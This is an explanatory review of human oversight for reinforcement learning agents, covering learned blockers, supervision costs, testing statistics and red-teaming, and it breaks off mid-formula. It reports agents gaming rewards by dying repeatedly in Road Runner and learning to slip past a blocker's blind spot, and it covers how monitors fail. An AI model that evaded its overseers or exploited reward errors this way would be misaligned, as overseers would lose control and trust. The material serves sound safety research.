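# Human oversight as a source of safety knowledge for learning agents: what supervision costs and how it can be scaled

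## What can people teach a learning agent about danger?

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes its behaviour in response to experience or feedback. Human oversight means that people watch, judge or restrict the agent while it learns to act or after it is deployed. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. People matter here because learning some facts this way would cause too much harm.

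Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building with an open staircase next to the lift. The state is its current situation, including where it stands, what it carries and who is in the way. Its actions are rolling forward, turning and waiting. The policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number that the robot is trained to maximize, say 10 for each delivered parcel and −0.1 for every second on the way. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent observes something of the state, acts, and in ordinary reinforcement learning receives a reward for that pair of state and action. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so that a parcel delivered soon counts for more than one delivered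 late.

### Why experience alone comes too late

A new robot can't predict what will happen if it rolls forward at the top of the stairs. It will lower its estimate of that action only after a bad reward, which comes after the fall. Learning also requires exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently look best to find out what they do. A common method is to pick an action at random a small share of the time. If that share is 5% and the robot has four actions, random choice alone will make it roll forward at the top of the stairs once in 80 visits on average, however well it behaves otherwise.

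Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that model-free agents, which keep no internal model of how the world responds to them, need prior knowledge to avoid a disastrous action before they have tried it or a similar one. Falling off a low kerb might teach a robot to avoid stairs, but only if its estimates carry over from kerbs to stairs.

Many harms during learning are tolerable. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic when the overseer, whoever judges the agent's actions, deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer decides this by judgement rather than by a formula. A car that drives too slowly while it learns is sub-optimal, but one that hits a pedestrian has caused a catastrophe. In *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, a set of slides on the same work, Evans sets a matching standard of zero catastrophes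 in both training and deployment.

Designers could write a penalty of −1,000 for a fall into the reward, but the agent receives the penalty only after it falls, so at best this prevents later falls. A hard-coded override acts beforehand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read agenda for research on accidents, gives the example of a robot helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it comes too close to the ground. The paper accepts that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Its counter-example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and so knocks over a vase in its path. The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and much else that nobody thought to list.

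Saunders and colleagues consider several other ways around the problem. An agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, though nobody can yet simulate people accurately enough for many of the tasks where safety matters most. It can start by imitating a person, though any departure from the imitated behaviour may be unsafe. An agent that builds a model of the world might work out that a drop is dangerous without falling, much as chemists avoid substances that no human has been exposed to. The argument from trial and error therefore does not apply to every agent. Agents built on large language models, for instance, start with a great deal of written knowledge about stairs. But they lack local knowledge, such as which door in a particular building opens onto a shaft, and have to get it from somebody who has it.

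### Seven ways of passing the knowledge on

A person who sees the robot heading for the stairs can press a stop button. What should the robot conclude? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every human signal as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour of the robot. Pressing the button stands for "the path so far, then standing still". Leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to take. The person picks option c with probability

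P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour behind option c, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how dependably the person picks the better one. If standing still is worth 2 more than going on and β is 1, the person presses with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. The robot runs the calculation backwards: after a press, it gives more weight to reward functions under which going on was bad. For a person who never errs, the press reduces to a plain inequality, r(stopping) ≥ r(going on).

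The inequality covers only the options in the set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal near a rug. A person who prefers the path around the rug to the path across it reveals that crossing is bad, but reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the whole route does show that the goal is good, since the person could have walked somewhere else.

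The same reasoning extends to the other common signals, here applied to the delivery robot.

| Signal | What the agent learns | What stays unsaid | Effort for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | This action is unacceptable in this state | Why, and where else the same danger lies | One quick decision, but constant watching |
| Correction | The altered path beats the robot's own | Anything the two paths have in common | High; the person must find something better |
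| Demonstration | This whole route is a good one | Dangers the person avoided without thinking; how to recover after straying | High, often physical |
| Comparison | Path A is better than path B | By how much, and whether either is acceptable | Low per answer, but many answers |
| Rating | Roughly how good this path was | Which part of it earned the mark | Moderate; scales are hard to use consistently |
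| Answer to a question | The point on which the agent was unsure | Dangers the agent had no reason to ask about | Low per answer, plus interruption |
| Written rule | A whole class of states, including new ones | Exceptions, borderline cases, unforeseen dangers | Thought at the start, little afterwards |

Comparisons show which of two behaviours a person prefers but not by how much, and this is a serious gap when teaching an agent about danger. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagine an action that a judge always values at 1 and a rival that the judge values at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The rival is worth 4 on average but loses most comparisons. In the same way, a dangerous action can win most comparisons. A short cut along the top of the stairs that saves a few seconds 99 times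 in 100 and ends in a fall once will win 99 comparisons out of 100. Developers would then train a reward model (a model that learns from such comparisons to score new behaviour) on a record in which the fall counts no more than a few lost seconds. Ratings can express the difference, but Casper and colleagues note that people calibrate them poorly and disagree with one another more than they do over comparisons.

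Blocking, by contrast, conveys little information overall, but what it conveys is about the danger itself. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much each kind of signal narrows the set of reward functions an agent could still believe in. With five signals of each kind in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed the set most and emergency stops least. With an unlimited supply, comparisons came first and stops were still last. A stop compares a path with a cut-off version of itself, so it carries information only about what lies along that path. Yet in a grid with lava, stops taught the agent more than comparisons between randomly drawn paths, because the stops clustered just before the lava, whereas two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. The teacher in these experiments was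 a program that knew the true reward, so the ranking describes the signals at their best. Blocking seems a good choice for a person with little time and one specific danger in mind, and random comparisons seem a poor way to teach about rare events.

A written rule is not tied to any single path the agent takes. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define descriptive feedback as a value attached to a set of features ("states like these are bad"). In their ten simulated environments, agents trained on descriptions generally performed best. However, their software computed those descriptions from the true reward, which a person writing rules does not have.

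Effort is harder to rank than the table makes it look. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people who demonstrate a task attend to some aspects of it and neglect others. A person may steer a robot arm carefully around a laptop but forget how close the coffee comes to a bystander. Their robot works out which aspects the demonstrations neglected, then asks the person to choose between two motions that differ only in those aspects. On a standard workload questionnaire, twelve people who answered such questions reported far less physical demand than twelve others who guided an arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7). Workload excluding physical demand was 20.1 for the first group and 22.7 for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of that size. The questions therefore reduced physical effort, but there is no good evidence that they reduced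 mental effort much. In an earlier user study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people did not find a system that added questions to demonstrations any easier to use than demonstrations alone, and several complained about the 45 seconds or so that the robot took to produce each question.

Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback that the system requests. They point out that volunteering takes more attention, because the person must also notice when feedback is needed. When people are free to step in and do not, an agent may treat their silence as approval, but that inference fails if they weren't paying attention.

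### During training and in use

All of these signals can serve two purposes. Supervision during training changes the policy, because the robot learns from each block or rating. Supervision in use guards against the policy's remaining mistakes, whether or not the robot learns from it. A safety driver who grabs the wheel may be both preventing a crash and providing training data.

A well-trained agent still needs a safeguard during deployment. Casper and colleagues list as a fundamental limitation that a policy can fail in deployment even when every reward in training was correct. If every staircase in the training building had yellow tape across the top step, a robot could earn perfect marks by learning to avoid yellow tape, then roll off the first untaped stairs it met. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations the agent meets no longer resemble the ones in its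 training data. More feedback from the same building would not have helped. In a related result, Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback from a single environment can still leave open which reward the teacher had in mind, in cases where feedback from a second environment with a different layout would settle it.

### Two ways for an overseer to be wrong

Any overseer, human or automated, can let a bad action through or stop a good one. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the overseer lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer stops. Suppose the robot proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 would end in a fall, and the overseer gives each one a danger score between 0 and 1 and stops everything above a threshold. With invented but plausible figures:

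| Threshold | Falls let through (of 20) | Miss rate | Good actions stopped (of 9,980) | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 20% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5% | 499 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 1,996 | 20% |

The overseer is no better at telling danger from safety in the last row than in the first. Lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more discerning overseer could reduce both. In the last row, the robot may never learn to reach the lift, because the lift is next to the stairs. Saunders and colleagues, who trained a program to take over a person's blocking decisions in Atari games, suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task.

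The zero in that table comes from only twenty cases, and an overseer with a true miss rate as high as 14% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching them all. Even an overseer who misses only 1% of unacceptable actions has a 63% chance of letting at least one through over 100 of them. A miss rate that would be excellent in most other work may therefore be far too high for an outcome that must not happen even once.

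### Too many actions, or too fast

A person could supply the judgement an agent lacks by checking every doubtful action, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an exploring agent may act too often for human checking to be practical, or too fast for a human to judge. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and a person would need 80 hours to review them at one second each. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), a plain-language companion to their agenda, made the milder point that a system asking for feedback too often would be annoying.

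Amodei and colleagues treated this as one case of scalable oversight, their name for the wider problem of keeping a system to an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. They identified two difficulties for exploration. First, the agent must judge well which of its actions are risky enough to need checking. This is somewhat circular, because an agent that could reliably identify risky actions would already have much of the knowledge it was supposed to get from the person. Second, the agent needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. The delivery robot can stand still at the top of the stairs, but a helicopter in mid-manoeuvre cannot safely stop and wait.

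## Can a program learn when a person would step in?

A person can't check every action of an agent that needs millions of them to learn, but could check the first few thousand and then let a program imitate those decisions. Saunders and colleagues ran the first clear test of this idea in 2017, on Atari video games. They called the program the blocker. It is a learned overseer, meaning a model trained to predict a human overseer's judgement.

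### From a person's decisions to a blocker

At each step the agent proposes an action *a* in the current state *s*, and the person lets it through or blocks it. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the researchers made a strip at the bottom of the screen off limits. If the paddle is high up and the agent proposes "down", the person does nothing. If the paddle is just above the strip and the agent proposes "down", the person blocks the move and sends "up" to the game instead. The agent then receives a large penalty in place of the reward the game would have given. It learns that moving down from there is bad, even though the paddle never enters the strip.

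The software stored every pair (*s*, *a*) with a label, blocked or allowed, so the person produced training data by keeping the agent safe. After 4.5 hours of this, with the game slowed down, the researchers paused play and trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier was a small neural network that took in the screen image and the proposed action and output a number between 0 and 1. The blocker stopped any action that scored above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold aiming to miss no catastrophes, and accepted some needless blocks as a result. The blocker then permanently replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

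The blocker also had to replace each action it blocked. Ideally it would have learned which replacements the person chose, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result under the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters the bottom strip | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
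| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement but still falls short of the aim of zero deaths, with about 1,000 in ten million frames.

The agents still learned to play when blocked. Evans reports that the blocked Pong agent ended with a slightly lower score than one that only received penalties, because the blocker also stopped some safe moves. Overall, though, blocked agents improved faster. The saving in human effort was large. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, and they estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of training. At that rate, 5 million frames would take about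 500 hours, so either they counted the two totals differently (the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame) or they understated the saving.

### Why penalties alone were not enough

To test whether an agent needs a blocker permanently, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that began under the same human blocking and then continued without any. These agents were still penalized for catastrophes, but nothing prevented them from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which makes the comparison weaker there.) The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them, whereas an ideal learner would have stopped after a few.

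One possible cause was chance. The Pong agent used A3C, a learning algorithm that gives each action a probability and then draws one at random using those probabilities, so it occasionally picks even a very improbable action. The other possibility was that continued learning was undoing the lesson. The researchers took a trained Pong agent, still under the blocker, and counted how often it tried to enter the strip. They repeated the count with the random draw switched off, with the learning rate (the size of each change to the network) set to zero, and with both changes.

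| Attempted catastrophes per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Action drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action always taken | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent kept learning increased attempts from about one in 83 games to one in 13. Stopping the learning cut the attempts to a quarter. The probability the trained agent assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. According to Evans, it was mostly near the low end but climbed periodically until a catastrophe occurred.

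Saunders and colleagues concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. ("Catastrophic" refers to the loss, not to dangerous actions.) Their test shows only that continued learning brings the attempts back. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains why. An agent that kept its estimates in a table would leave the entry for "down, just above the strip" unchanged until it went back there. A neural network keeps all its estimates in the same set of weights, so an update for any other situation can shift this one too. Once the agent avoids the strip, it gets no new experience there to correct the drift. Eventually it goes back, is penalized and learns the lesson again. A bigger penalty doesn't help, because its influence ends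 when the last bad experience drops out of the data the agent trains on.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on a separate store of dangerous states that are never discarded, and the agent's estimate of a state's value is reduced in proportion to that probability. On toy problems, their agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. But the fear model has to learn from catastrophes that have already happened, and it penalises dangerous states without blocking the actions that lead to them. Human blocking provides examples of dangerous actions before they cause harm, and a blocker trained on those examples will not forget them if its training has stopped.

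Forgetting remains a problem for agents that must stay safe while they learn. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent whose actions were never blocked reached a reasonable reward in a small grid world with lava, but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed every one or two million steps. The methods generally failed to both respect safety limits and retain earlier skills.

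How much an agent forgets also depends on how it trains. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that language models forget less under reinforcement learning than when they learn to copy example answers, which they attribute to training on the model's own outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same result for language models and simulated robots. However, *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning algorithms that replay stored experience forget less than those that, like A3C, learn only from the current policy's behavior. Agents built on language models may therefore retain a lesson better than the Pong agent did, but forgetting less is not enough when a single lapse is unacceptable.

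### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the player is a bird chased by a coyote. If the bird dies at the right moment, it has to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent scores more points than it would on the second. Agents often discover this and die repeatedly to collect more points. The researchers hoped the blocker would stop this by preventing every death on the first level.

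Their first blocker worked well for 16 million frames. The agent then began moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The blocker failed to detect the danger, presumably because that corner looks unlike the rest of the screen. In preliminary runs, agents had found other ways past an earlier version.

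The agent needed no knowledge of the blocker to do this. It tries many ways of dying through random exploration, is penalised for those the blocker detects, and learns to repeat any that the blocker misses because they earn extra points. Suppose a blocker detects 99 of 100 equally common ways of dying. Its miss rate is 1% at first, but rises to 100% once the agent has settled on the hundredth way. A learning agent in effect searches for its overseer's mistakes, and a test on early data gives little warning of which ones it will find. Agents that train against a reward model exploit its errors in much the same way.

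Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 frames that had trained the blocker for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. Average deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Some of the improvement may be luck, since a retrained network could make different mistakes even with the same labels, and the researchers did not test for that. Still, a few wrong labels could plausibly do this much damage, because examples of danger are scarce. In Pong only about 120 of some 20,000 labelled observations were catastrophic, so marking a dozen of them "safe" would have mislabelled a tenth of the dangerous examples. The researchers found some of the mistakes by looking for frames where the trained blocker disagreed with the human label, which is much quicker than checking every frame again.

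People can also search for blind spots before the agent finds them. Evans suggested red-teaming, in which people invent dangerous cases to fool the blocker and then add them to its training data. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tried this on a program that continues stories. A classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character came to harm. With a very cautious threshold, it missed 2 of 2,447 harmful sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Those mistaken rejections mattered little because the program could propose another sentence.

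After three rounds of attack and retraining, contractors with a purpose-built tool could still find new failures, but it took them 26 minutes instead of 13. The miss rate on ordinary sentences was 2 in 2,447 both before and after, so a test using only those sentences would not have shown the original weakness or the improvement.

### One blocker for many agents

A blocker would save far more human time if it could also supervise agents other than the one it learned from. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues used the same blocker to supervise A3C agents with different designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and a "catastrophe loving" agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents could still master the game.

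Evans found that the Pong blocker had learned more or less a height on the screen. The person had never let the paddle come closer than 20 units to a reference point, so the training data contained nothing below that. The blocker stopped "down" moves just above 20 and hardly any beyond 23. Below 20, it still stopped every "down" move, but it also pointlessly stopped most "up" moves. With such a simple boundary, a new agent has few ways to create situations unlike those in the training data. The ways to die in Road Runner are much more varied, so the success in Pong is weak evidence that a blocker for a complicated danger would transfer as well.

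Coding agents are a recent and more demanding case. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to check each action of a coding agent before it runs. The larger model raised the share of 50 programming tasks completed from 30% to 44% for one agent, from 20% to 30% for a second, and from 60% to 66% for a third, a gain of only three tasks. This overseer is meant to help agents finish tasks, a goal that tolerates more mistakes than preventing every catastrophe does. With the first agent, 27 of the overseer's 242 interventions did harm.

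Two of the lessons from Atari reappear, however. Versions of the overseer with weaker training raised fewer false alarms but missed more needed interventions, and the agent then completed only 34% or 36% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, whereas after a miss the faulty action goes ahead. Labels were also a problem, as human checkers rejected 25.3% of the candidate interventions that a large language model had proposed.

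### What the games left out

The catastrophes in these experiments were invented, and the agent could avoid each of them at the last moment. That made the overseer's job easy, since recognising immediate danger takes no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. Evans gives the example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking at the last moment is useless. He suggests the overseer could block actions well before they become dangerous, which also allows for human error and may give the blocker a simpler rule to learn. But the agent then loses some freedom to act near the danger.

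*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a later method in which the agent learns from human feedback and a model of how its surroundings behave, without relying on last-moment rescues. This reduced unsafe behaviour about tenfold compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Unsafe behaviour could fall close to zero where people can collect the training data without acting unsafely themselves.

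The overseers were two of the paper's own authors, who had helped decide what counted as a catastrophe and only had to apply their own rule. Ordinary users are much less predictable. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent, then trained models to predict when a user would take over. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted interventions that were real with the share of real interventions that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step. Its accuracy over all steps was 85.3%, the same as a model that never predicts an intervention.

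Some of these users hardly ever stepped in, while others did so often. They stepped in to correct errors and to act on preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Newer models may predict better than the ones in this study, but unspoken preferences don't appear on the screen. The Pong blocker's task was much easier because it had to learn a fixed rule about something visible.

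A blocker also learns only from what the agent tries while the person is watching. In Space Invaders, the agent was penalised for shooting the left-hand barrier, so it stayed to the left of it. For many games it never went near the other two barriers, so the person could not label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. That is easy in a video game, but a real agent may reach a new kind of danger only after months of use. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that the person must then either watch the whole time or rely on some way to detect new situations and call the person back.

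## How much human time does supervision take?

A little over four hours of human supervision was enough for Pong, but only because the danger was simple and the agent ran into it often. Saunders and colleagues put both conditions into a formula for the time C that a person spends overseeing the agent before a blocker can take over:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time the person needs for one observation (a state together with the action the agent proposes), ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs to learn from. To see N catastrophic proposals, the person has to review ρ × N proposals in total, at an average of t seconds each.

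### From four hours to a year

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. The ratio ρ was only 166 because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden strip. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the strip, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated how much human time supervision would have taken if the agent had been trained on a similar game and avoided the strip from the start. The last row of the table shows the same case at 0.1 seconds per label, which they regard as the limit of human speed.

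| Agent | Seconds per label (t) | Observations per catastrophe (ρ) | Catastrophes needed (N) | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to Pong | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Already avoids the strip | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 2,667 hours |
| Already avoids the strip, fastest possible labels | 0.1 | 100,000 | 120 | 333 hours |

The middle figure is the paper's "110 days", counted in 24-hour days. A person working eight hours a day would need 333 days to teach a program the position of a line on a screen. Faster labelling helps, but it can reduce t only eightfold, whereas ρ rose about six hundredfold.

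The ratio is also high when the danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, the character can die by walking off a ledge. The learning algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take a person at least a year. Even a year without breaks would leave only about a third of a second per frame. They concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments such as Minecraft.

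### Why a safer agent costs more to supervise

An agent that rarely does anything dangerous needs 600 times as much supervision because the blocker learns mainly from examples of danger, and a careful agent provides few of them. Almost every action the person labels is safe, and the blocker learns almost nothing from those.

An agent with a good record in another environment may still need a blocker because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, nobody can be sure it will generalise perfectly to the new one. Agents built on large language models are probably closer to the experienced Pong player than to the beginner, because they know about many common dangers before anyone starts to supervise them. Their overseers should therefore expect a high ρ from the first day.

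For the same reason, faster learning can increase or reduce the human time needed. An agent that needs less experience would save time in Montezuma's Revenge by reaching all the ledges sooner. But in Pong it would learn to avoid the strip sooner, and would stop producing examples before the blocker had enough. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or that have practised seeking out catastrophes in a simulator, so that the person sees and blocks many dangerous attempts early. They also suggest asking people to explain what made an action catastrophic. Each label would then take longer, but the blocker might need fewer of them.

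### The cost of checking the blocker

The formula covers training a blocker but not testing it. Suppose the blocker lets a catastrophe through on a fraction p of observations. The chance of no failures in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is at least 5% satisfies n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

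To support a failure rate of one in a million, a person has to label about three million observations and find no failures. At 0.8 seconds per label, this takes about 670 hours, roughly 150 times as long as the labelling that trained the Pong blocker. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million labels. Even a failure rate of one in a million allows about five catastrophes in five million actions.

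Three million labels may not even be enough, because the rule assumes independent trials. Neighbouring frames of a video game are nearly identical, so a thousand of them may be equivalent to only a few independent trials.

The check takes much less time if people can produce dangerous cases on purpose. The failure rate is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous multiplied by the blocker's miss rate. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, a miss rate of 10% brings the failure rate down to one in a million, and about 30 dangerous cases without a miss are enough to support that figure. Waiting for 30 such cases to turn up means labelling three million observations, but labelling 30 ready-made ones takes less than a minute. This works only if the ready-made cases resemble the ones the agent will actually propose and the share of dangerous proposals stays at one in 100,000. That share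 will rise if the agent discovers a gap in the blocker that earns it more reward, as it did in Road Runner. A stricter standard also requires more cases. If the Pong researchers had kept all 120 of their catastrophic examples for testing, a perfect result would have supported a miss rate of 2.5% at best.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar argument about testing AI models with harmful prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts. A model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is only about a quarter less likely to produce this result than one that does harm once in 2,000, so the result barely helps to tell them apart. Now suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a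 harmful answer. The numbers are illustrative, and finding such an attack may take skilled people a long time.

Testers can also save time by stopping early when a policy looks unable to pass. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the certification of trained policies, recommends adding test episodes only while a pass still looks feasible, instead of fixing a large number such as 10,000 in advance. For a simulated four-legged robot, about 45 episodes without a failure were enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. That is a modest standard, and the time saved is mostly on policies that turn out to be bad, since a good policy still has to go through the whole series.

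### Why the bill can come back

A blocker's clean record is evidence only about the situations in which it was tested. The first Road Runner blocker's early successes did not predict how it would perform once the agent moved to an unfamiliar corner of the screen. Saunders and colleagues suggest several periods of human oversight, with the person returning to label new examples whenever the agent's behaviour begins to change.

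Each return to supervision takes more human time, and later returns may take much more than the first. By then the agent has usually learned to avoid the obvious dangers, so the person must watch many safe actions for each dangerous one, as with the experienced Pong agent. The check must also be repeated if the old test cases no longer resemble what the agent does. An organisation that updated its agent every month and repeated the 670-hour check each time would spend about 8,000 hours a year on it, full-time work for more than four people.

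How many attempts a clean record covers also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task made up of several steps. Suppose the agent fails ten times out of ten at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends it back to the beginning, this record supports a chance of at most 1% that it completes the task within 169 single-step attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chances in use never exceed its chances in the test, whatever has happened before, which the test does not check. Similarly, an agent that can keep returning to the place where it nearly got past a blocker is harder to stop than one that starts afresh each time.

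### Showing the person more danger

Several research groups have since tried to reduce the factors in the formula, mostly by giving the agent a learned model of its environment. This model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can test a plan before acting on it.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tested this in two small grid worlds, one with squares on fire and one with an island surrounded by water. Their agent explored at random for 50 episodes to learn the model. For the next 150, it planned by simulating many random action sequences and taking the first step of the best one. The successful routes then gave an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a head start. A person blocked dangerous actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, which would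 take about 13 minutes at the Pong rate, and then an automated blocker took over.

The random exploration gave the person a better mix of safe and dangerous actions to label. On the island, Prakash and colleagues compared blockers trained on this data with blockers trained on data from an ordinary agent.

| Labelled steps | Miss rate, model-based data | Needless blocks, model-based data | Miss rate, ordinary data | Needless blocks, ordinary data |
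|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 31% | 2% | 47% |
| 750 | 8% | 20% | 0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 19% | 4% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The better data mainly reduced needless blocks, which are given as a share of all blocks. Misses were rare with either kind of data, and they fluctuate enough to suggest a small test set.

During training, the planning agent with a blocker entered the water 22 times, compared with 157 times for the ordinary agent with a blocker. Planning explains some of this difference, since without blockers the planning agent entered 100 times and the ordinary agent 188 times. The blocker helped the ordinary agent surprisingly little, given that it had missed only 4% of dangerous actions in the test, possibly because a blocked agent stays at the water's edge and tries again, so a low miss rate per attempt still adds up to many accidents. Prakash and colleagues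 deliberately used blockers that were still imperfect, to make the differences between methods easier to see.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced both the time per label and the ratio ρ. The human labeler only had to say whether the agent was touching an obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds. A learned model predicted the states up to ten steps ahead under the agent's current policy, and four networks trained on the human labels estimated how dangerous those states were. If the average estimate was too high, a planner replaced the action. To keep ρ low, the researchers sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle. They also hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to avoid it too soon.

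Human oversight took about three hours for a sliding puck and a robot arm, and about five for a four-legged robot. Pong needed a similar amount of time. At 0.1 seconds per label, even three hours is enough for about 108,000 labels, roughly five times as many as in Pong. But Xu and colleagues' method could deal with harder dangers. One version of the puck needed several steps to brake, so blocking it at the last moment was useless. The 2017 scheme, given the same blocker, protected a puck that could stop at once but not this one. Xu and colleagues came close to zero catastrophes with both pucks.

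Starting the agent next to a hazard saves time only if someone already knows where the hazard is, so it doesn't help find new ones. Hiding the penalty is easier to justify in a simulator, where a collision does no damage. Xu and colleagues note that a person could intercept the agent just before contact and label that move as unsafe, but the person would still have to see the collision coming.

### Judging dangers that never happened

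If the learned model is good enough, the person need not wait for the agent to approach a danger at all. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used a model to generate imagined behaviour and asked for a label of good, unsafe or neutral on each step. A reward model learned from the labels, and only then did the agent act. The method looks for the behaviour τ that maximises

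J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

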